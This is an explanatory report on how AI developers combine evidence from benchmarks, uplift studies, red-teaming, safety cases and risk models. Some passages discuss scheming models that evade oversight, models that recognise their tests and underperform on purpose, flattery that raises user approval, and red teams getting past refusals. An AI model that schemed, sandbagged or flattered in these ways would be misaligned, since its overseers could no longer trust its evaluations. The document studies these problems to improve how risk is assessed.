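Readers can judge whether a study is large enough by comparing its margin of error with the smallest effect that would change the decision. The same study can be large enough for one question but too small for another. In METR's coding study, the 24-point gap between maintainers' approval and test scores had a standard error of 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. METR also estimated that maintainers' approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points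 a year with a standard error of 12.1. With that much uncertainty, approval could have been rising anywhere from 20 points a year faster than test scores to 28 points slower.

A stricter standard of proof makes this problem worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter level is useful against exaggerated claims that AI makes people more productive. But in a study of dangerous help, it would reduce power from 50% to about 20% and raise the likelihood ratio for a null result from 0.53 to about 0.8. A null result would then provide little reassurance, though readers might think the stricter test was more careful. The guidelines also recommend reporting estimates with confidence intervals, which avoid this problem.

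### Results that had gone out of date

METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, while later records show developers producing much more code. To find out how much of this conflict comes from newer models, researchers would have to repeat the trial with a current model and current tools. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the improvement during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the programs through which developers use the models, and criticises METR for not testing with them. If the post is right, a trial of a new model with old tools would miss much of the change. Testing the old and new models with both the old and new tools would separate the two effects.

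An old study can conflict with another source for reasons other than its age. When METR ran its trial, the leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so the slowdown it found was surprising. METR now says the slowdown is slightly less surprising because maintainers' judgments differ from automatic test results. The benchmark and the trial were equally old, so they probably disagreed because they measured different things.

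### A score that rises with the fault

OpenAI judged the GPT-4o update partly by users' approval, which flattery increases. A company can test whether its approval ratings have this problem by also collecting them for a positive control, a deliberately sycophantic version of the model. If that version gets more approval than the normal one, approval cannot count as evidence against sycophancy. Paid volunteers could have rated the sycophantic version, so OpenAI would not have had to expose ordinary users to it. OpenAI already had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made it part of its release process.

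### Averages that hide a failure

Waymo's low overall crash rate and its failures around school buses are both real. A rare situation has little effect on an average. Suppose 1% of the cases in a test are of a rare kind, and a system handles only 40% of those correctly but 99% of the rest. Its overall score is 98.4%, almost the same as its score on ordinary cases.

Breaking results down by subgroup usually exposes such a failure, but only if the results include the relevant event. No breakdown of Waymo's crashes would have revealed the Austin violations, which show up only in a count of violations by type of encounter.

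Benchmarks can have similar gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in a model's internal activity to identify which concepts a benchmark covers. In LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a benchmark made from chatbot conversations, step-by-step mathematical explanation was among the best-covered concepts, and refusing inappropriate requests was among the worst-covered. A good average score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses inappropriate requests.

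Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If nothing is wrong and someone tests 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look bad. A bad result in one subgroup is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that subgroup before withdrawing a system, unless the harm from waiting could be too serious.

### Why averaging the sources goes wrong

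Averaging works well when several sources measure the same quantity and their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. It does not remove a bias. Suppose an automatic grader overstates a model's success rate by 24 points, with a standard error of 2, while a smaller expert review has no bias and a standard error of 6. The usual method weights each result by one over its squared standard error, which gives the grader 90% of the weight. The average is then nearly 22 points too high, but its standard error of 1.9 makes it look more precise than either source alone.

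When the sources measure different things, their average may not describe anything. Suppose 90% of novices can get the knowledge they need from a model, but only 5% have the manual skill to use it. The average is 47.5%, although at most 5% can complete the task. For a fault that can do harm by itself, the average understates the risk instead. Astra attacked 0% of the time in one test and 29% in another. An average of about 15% would hide the fact that its behaviour depends on the situation, and a decision-maker needs to know which situation customers will create.

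Choosing better weights helps only a little. Chang and colleagues fitted a formula to predict how accurately people would answer each question with a model's help, based on how accurate the people and the model were separately. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63 with the real results, so they explained only 30% to 40% of the variation. Some of the rest was noise, because the study measured users' accuracy on each question imperfectly. But the weights were fitted to known outcomes, which nobody has for a biological attack.

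The best argument for averaging is that it stops people from picking whichever result suits them. Deciding in advance which source to use for each question also prevents this, without mixing unlike measurements.

### Which outcomes anyone can count

Waymo and its critics can eventually settle many of their disagreements by counting crashes and traffic violations, though deaths are still too rare to compare.

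Coding outcomes can be counted, but it is less clear what the counts mean. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 proposed code changes and found that, for both human and AI-written changes, the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether the project accepted them. Acceptance is therefore partly evidence about who sent the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 changes written by AI agents had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. Acceptance of a change with no recorded review does not show that anybody checked the code. Measurements of the pace of AI research are also hard to interpret. METR could measure Anthropic's gains on benchmarks but had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI.

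Tests for catastrophic misuse can't be calibrated against real outcomes, because there are none. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary, reports on a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for those with only the internet. These results suggest that the models help and are improving, but they don't show how close a protocol with about four critical failures is to working, since one such failure may be enough to ruin it.

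Waiting is not an acceptable way to resolve that uncertainty, but researchers can test the same people on planning and then on harmless laboratory work to see whether those who write better plans also succeed more often in the lab. If they do not, a developer should give plan-writing scores much less weight in decisions about weapons.

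## How to assemble the evidence and decide

Once a developer understands why its sources disagree, it still has to use them to make one decision. Suppose a developer has built a model that writes and runs code, and must decide whether to add safeguards before releasing it to the public. The safeguards would block some legitimate security work. Without them, the model might help people with basic programming skills break into small businesses' networks.

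### Planning before testing

The company should begin by writing down the decision and the claim that would justify it, stated more specifically than "the model is safe" so that it can be tested. For example, the claim could be that, for six months after release, this version of the model will not raise novices' success rate at such break-ins from about 10% to 20% or more when used with the tools and ordinary safeguards customers will have.

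The company can then list the ways the claim could be false and, for each one, choose a source of evidence that could reveal it. It should also decide beforehand which results would count as warnings, and note what it still wouldn't know.

| How the claim could be false | Evidence that could reveal it | Result that would count as a warning | What the company would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
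| The model can break into networks by itself | Public benchmark and held-out tasks | A clearly higher score than the last model released without the safeguards | Whether a novice could direct it |
| The model makes novices more successful | Uplift study on a practice network | A statistically significant rise in break-ins | Whether real networks are as easy to attack |
| Users can get round the model's refusals | Red-teaming | A method that a novice could copy | How many people would find the method |
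| Customers misuse the model in ways nobody tested | Monitoring of a limited early release | Any confirmed attack | What users do outside the logs |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Replays of real work, study of its internal activity | Worse behaviour than in the tests | Whether the model also recognises the replays |

Kaur recommends that developers preregister their harm categories, the rates they want to detect, their sampling plans and their decision criteria, so that they cannot reinterpret a bad result. The criteria should include the loss ratio and the starting odds, since a company that chooses them after seeing the results can justify almost any decision.

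No plan covers everything, so a company can depart from its plan when something unexpected happens, as long as it records what it changed and why. For example, OpenAI would have been wrong to ignore its agents' attack on Hugging Face just because none of its planned tests had looked for such behaviour. For each gap that remains, a named person should either accept the risk or narrow the release to avoid it.

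The decision also needs an expiry date, because developers keep working to add abilities that could make the claim false. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, raise this concern about a safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months, but did not tie that period to any measurable conditions. Barrett and colleagues say an AI safety case should name the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider deployment or new information about threats. A supplier may also change its model without telling the companies that build on it.

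### Safety cases

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do this harmful thing". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. In the invented case, one defeater would be that the practice network is harder to break into than a real one.

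Engineers have long used safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, which they build to detailed specifications from parts that behave predictably. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues conclude that an AI safety case has to rely more on statistics and on comparisons with existing systems, and that developers have to keep revising it.

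DeepMind's case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model used inside the company could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth meant that the model could evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans, and situational awareness meant that it knew enough about itself and its surroundings to act on that knowledge. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

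Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found that its main claim was much broader than its reasoning. DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

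The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it had inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure meets it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Because both were accidents, they do not show how easily a scheming model could cause such damage on purpose, but they suffice to show that a single accepted change can cause severe harm. DeepMind would therefore need evidence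 that its oversight could catch such a change.

The tests were also less varied than they appeared. In nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each failure had a likelihood ratio of 0.7, 11 independent failures would divide the odds of danger by about 50, while three would divide them by about 3. A model might also fail because it uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it.

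Two of the reviewers weighed the results using confirmation theory, which makes the same comparison as a likelihood ratio. They found the exercise valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs were not directly useful. They graded the strength of the evidence in words instead of numbers. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the specific skills tested, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

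Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, tried to find flaws in its argument, and held that argument to the standard for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have intended it to meet. Their review is therefore good evidence of gaps in the published case, but it provides little evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Quantitative risk models

A safety case can show that an argument has gaps without showing how much they matter. Numbers make one difficulty clear: if a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and a developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only 60% sure of the conclusion. A quantitative risk model instead starts from the harm and estimates how likely each step towards it is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe such a method, developed at the organisation SaferAI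 and tried mainly on cyberattacks. For one type of attack, the basic calculation is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, and an attempt succeeds only if the attackers get into the network (50%), reach the important files (20%) and force the victim to pay (10%). One attempt in 100 succeeds, so there are ten successes a year. If each does $1 million of damage, the yearly total is $10 million. If a model doubles the chance of reaching the files, the total rises to $20 million. If it also lets each group make twice as many attempts, the total rises to $40 million. A test of hacking skill would detect only the first change.

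Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI from historical records and experts' advice, then use benchmark results to estimate how a model would change it. They ask experts to imagine that a benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate an attacker's chance of completing a given step of an attack with that model's help. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to link benchmark scores to risk. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them, giving a range as well as a best guess. A simulation draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

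Red-teaming results, uplift studies and incident reports could in principle also serve as indicators. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive options, but chose benchmarks because they are cheaper and work across many models. In the invented case, a company could use its uplift study to estimate novices' chance of getting into a network, and use the benchmark only for steps the study did not cover.

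There is little evidence that such estimates are accurate. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. With only three chances to miss one, his true miss rate could have been as high as 63%. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who are hard to find, so the researchers also tried language models as estimators. The language models' answers closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. Estimates that the researchers based on two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, but both sets could still be wrong.

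Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the risk of rare, enormous losses and is biased towards attacks that resemble past ones. It also leaves out some connections between its parts. For example, it does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although a higher chance of success may attract more of them.

A developer can use a risk model inside a safety case. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort attackers need to get past its safeguards. The developer puts that estimate and the results of capability tests into a model of how many people the extra effort would deter. After release, it keeps updating its risk estimate with new evidence, such as jailbreaks it pays people to report, and strengthens the safeguards if the risk becomes unacceptable.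 Monitoring therefore has a defined role in the decision, which it lacks in many portfolios.

### Combining five results

A Bayesian calculation is simpler, since it needs only the starting odds and a likelihood ratio for each result. Suppose the company in the invented case starts with odds of danger of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The model does well on a public benchmark and on held-out hacking tasks, and the company judges each result to be twice as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. An uplift study with 50% power finds no significant effect. A red team finds a way past the refusals that a novice could copy, which has a ratio of 3. A quiet month of limited release has a ratio of 0.9. If the sources are independent, then

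odds of danger = 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 0.53 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.43

which is a probability of 59%.

However, the benchmark and the held-out tasks probably test similar skills, so a model that does well on one will usually do well on the other, whether or not it is dangerous. The company should therefore estimate how much more likely the held-out result is from a dangerous model than from a safe one, given the benchmark score. If the ratio is 1.3 instead of 2, the final probability that the model is dangerous is 48%.

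| Evidence, in order | Ratio if independent | Probability of danger | Ratio allowing for overlap | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| Public benchmark | 2 | 33% | 2 | 33% |
| Held-out tasks | 2 | 50% | 1.3 | 39% |
| Null uplift study | 0.53 | 35% | 0.53 | 26% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 61% | 3 | 51% |
| Quiet monitoring | 0.9 | 59% | 0.9 | 48% |

Whether this correction matters depends on the loss ratio. If leaving out needed safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding needless ones, the company should add them whenever the probability of danger exceeds 4.8%. Both results are far above that, so a company with this ratio has no reason to spend weeks measuring the overlap. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the company would add the safeguards on the first calculation but leave them out on the second. With these figures, the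 overlap changes the decision only if the loss ratio is between about 0.70 and 1.07.

The overlap can matter again at different starting odds. With a loss ratio of 20 and starting odds of 1 to 100, the probability is 5.4% if the sources are independent and 3.6% if they overlap, and the cut-off lies between the two. A company in that position could test for overlap by checking whether, for its earlier models, held-out scores helped predict the results of uplift studies beyond what the benchmark scores already predicted.

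A larger uplift study might be a better use of the money. A null result from a study with 90% power would have lowered the probability to 23%, or 16% allowing for the overlap. Safeguards would still be justified at a loss ratio of 20, but the decision would change for someone who thought the two mistakes were equally bad and had assumed the sources were independent.

### When a model recognises its tests

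Two similar tests share only some of their errors, but evaluation awareness could distort every behavioural test at once. Suppose there is a probability a that a dangerous model would recognise all the tests and behave just as an acceptable model would. If it did not recognise them, three clean results would have likelihood ratios of r₁, r₂ and r₃. The combined ratio is then

a + (1 − a) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

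If each clean result cuts the odds of danger tenfold, three independent ones cut them a thousandfold. But if there is a one in five chance that the model recognises all three tests, the odds fall only about fivefold. If each test instead had its own separate one in five chance of being fooled, the odds would still fall about 46-fold. The combined evidence is weak mainly because the tests can all be fooled for the same reason, so adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

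Kaur makes the argument in a more general form. If a model follows one strategy whenever it classifies a situation as a test, all the behavioural tests together can provide no more information about its safety than that strategy reveals. This is a mathematical limit and does not show how often current models behave this way.

The evidence on that question is incomplete but worrying. As noted earlier, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra often said it was being evaluated. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they think nobody is watching. A model that mentions a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so these reports do not give a value for a.

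Evaluation awareness mainly weakens reassuring results. In the invented case, the benchmark, held-out tasks and red-teaming all produced warnings, which a model trying to look harmless would have avoided, so only the uplift study's null result needs correcting. If there is a one in five chance that the model held back from helping the volunteers, that result's likelihood ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.62, and the final probability from 59% to 63%.

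A company whose tests all find no problems has more reason to worry that its model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It needs at least one source of evidence that does not depend on behaviour in recognisable tests, such as monitoring of real use or research into the model's internal activity. It can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in replays of real work. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind acknowledged that its model might have underperformed deliberately, but neither used a method to prevent this nor calculated how it would affect the conclusion.

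### The case against weighing evidence with numbers

Critics of formal weighing can say that the 59% in the example is false precision because the five likelihood ratios behind it are guesses. If the company reduced each ratio by 30%, the probability of danger would fall from 59% to 19%, even though each change might look reasonable by itself. A company could probably find inputs that produce the answer it wants.

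Barrett and colleagues left numbers out of their main findings for similar reasons. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Better calculations also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would hold in deployment.

Murray and colleagues reply that numbers make it easier to discover mistakes. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage stays the same, its developers have good reason to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Verbal judgements can also hide the same guesses. A company that calls its evidence "reassuring on balance" has still decided how much each result counts, but nobody else can see how. The two groups overlap, since Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed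 to both papers.

This reply works well for common cybercrime, where victims and insurers can count losses. It is weaker for catastrophes, because there may be no record to check a forecast against until the catastrophe has happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on actual harm is scarce even for existing AI risks.

Numbers are most useful for showing whether a disagreement affects the decision. At a loss ratio of 20, the company should add safeguards whether the probability of danger is 59% or 19%. It should add them even if it ignores all three warnings, because the null uplift study and the quiet month still leave an 11% probability. The company can therefore act without agreeing on one figure. If reasonable inputs gave probabilities on both sides of the cut-off, it should study the input that changes the result most, and meanwhile choose the option that is easier to reverse.

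In a public report, a range with its assumptions is better than a single probability. A company should not write a rule that permits release whenever the calculated risk falls below a fixed number, because staff under pressure to launch would choose the inputs to the calculation. Verbal arguments about what each test measures are still necessary, and the DeepMind review shows how much reviewers can learn from them without any calculation.

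### Who should check the evidence

People who write a safety case for their own product tend to notice the evidence that supports it, so someone outside the company should check it. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, even though the reviewers only examined a written argument. But companies often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR. Finishing the DeepMind review in two weeks would have taken about eight people working full-time. Developers could give reviewers more time by sharing the claim, the test plan and a draft of the argument while they are still training the model.

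Reviewers also need more than the final scores. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to provide the prompts, tools and thresholds behind each test, explain why they chose those thresholds, and state what evidence would overturn the conclusion. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions.

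Complete independence is difficult in such a small field. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, access similar to that of its own employees. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the DeepMind review and a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that reviewers with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave too few competent reviewers, so disclosing the connections and using a second group with different ties is more practical.

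A good review achieves little if the company does not act on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, so the figure may overstate how often they did nothing. But outsiders cannot tell which problems were fixed, and the next reviewer will find it harder to judge whether an unexplained fix worked.

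The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers some of these points. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to maintain technical controls, an internal oversight team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The committee could help with the lack of follow-up that the Belfer Center describes. However, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company could choose an undemanding evaluator and still keep its promise.

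The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing AI, but the public cannot judge its standards. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about it. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. There are good reasons to keep dangerous test questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the claims the tests are meant to support or to the rules for what happens after a bad result.

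The EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more emphasis on the developer's own analysis. Murray and colleagues say the code stresses systematic risk modelling, and they designed their method for the four kinds of risk it covers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer could follow the code carefully and produce a useful risk model that no outsider had tested.

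State audit laws in the US could fill part of this gap, depending on what they require auditors to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve a company whose procedures are weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An audit law would do more good if it guaranteed evaluators the 20 working days they often need, according to their own voluntary standard, and required the company to publish a reply to every serious finding.
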